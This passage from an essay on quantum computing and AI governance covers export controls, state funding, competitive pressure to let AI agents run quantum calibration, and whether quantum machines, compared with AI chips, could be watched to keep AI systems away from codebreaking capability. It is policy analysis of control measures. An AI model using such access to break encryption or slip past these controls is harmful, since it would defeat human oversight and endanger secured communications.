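Keeping quantum computers under human control would not determine which humans control them. A state that used one to read its rivals' messages would gain only at their expense. Medicines and materials found by simulation could benefit many more people, though the company that owned the patents would benefit first.

Western export controls are partly an attempt to slow rivals before quantum technology is in wide commercial use. Researchers at the International Institute for Strategic Studies call this approach "anticipatory containment", but they conclude that export restrictions alone won't determine who leads, according to The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy*. The calibration and maintenance experiments support this conclusion, because both took place in Beijing about two years after the US controls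 began. Governments are also funding the technology. In October 2026 the Pentagon offered PsiQuantum a conditional loan of $150 million. In December the European Commission announced plans to spend up to €50 billion on quantum computing and AI to avoid falling behind the United States and China, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Quantum Leap* (2026).

This competition makes it harder to keep AI away from the machines, especially when an advantage over human rivals is worth a lot. A laboratory that banned AI agents might need a full day for a calibration that its rival's agent finished in five hours. If each side fears that the other will break its codes first, neither will want to accept that delay, even to preserve a human advantage over AI.

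Sevilla and Moreno asked whether the concentration of quantum computers in a few hands might also affect the race to build advanced AI. It probably won't have much effect while quantum hardware offers no practical help in training large models. If that changed, a company with both technologies would have a better chance of combining them.

### Quantum computers and AI chips as points of control

Quantum computers are easier to watch than AI chips. There are millions of advanced AI chips, many already in data centres around the world, and smugglers can move them in ordinary freight. Large quantum computers are few enough that a government could send an inspector to every one in its territory.

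The supply of quantum computers is harder to cut off than the supply of advanced chips, however. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Quantum computing has no comparable bottleneck, because engineers can build qubits from superconducting circuits, trapped ions, neutral atoms or light. A country that couldn't buy the refrigerators that superconducting circuits need could work on another kind of qubit.

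Restricting quantum computers would also achieve less than restricting AI chips. An AI system can't run without chips, so limits on them affect everything it does, from writing software to finding weaknesses in encryption. Without a quantum computer, it would lack only the few abilities for which no classical method is good enough. If a government can enforce only one kind of control, controls on AI chips are the better choice.

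Controls on quantum access would be most useful from when the first codebreaking machine arrives until the last important RSA or elliptic-curve signature is replaced. Replacing the signatures faster would shorten that period, and finishing before the machine arrives would eliminate it. Replacement is also the more reliable protection, because it doesn't require every owner of a quantum computer to keep every AI system away from it.
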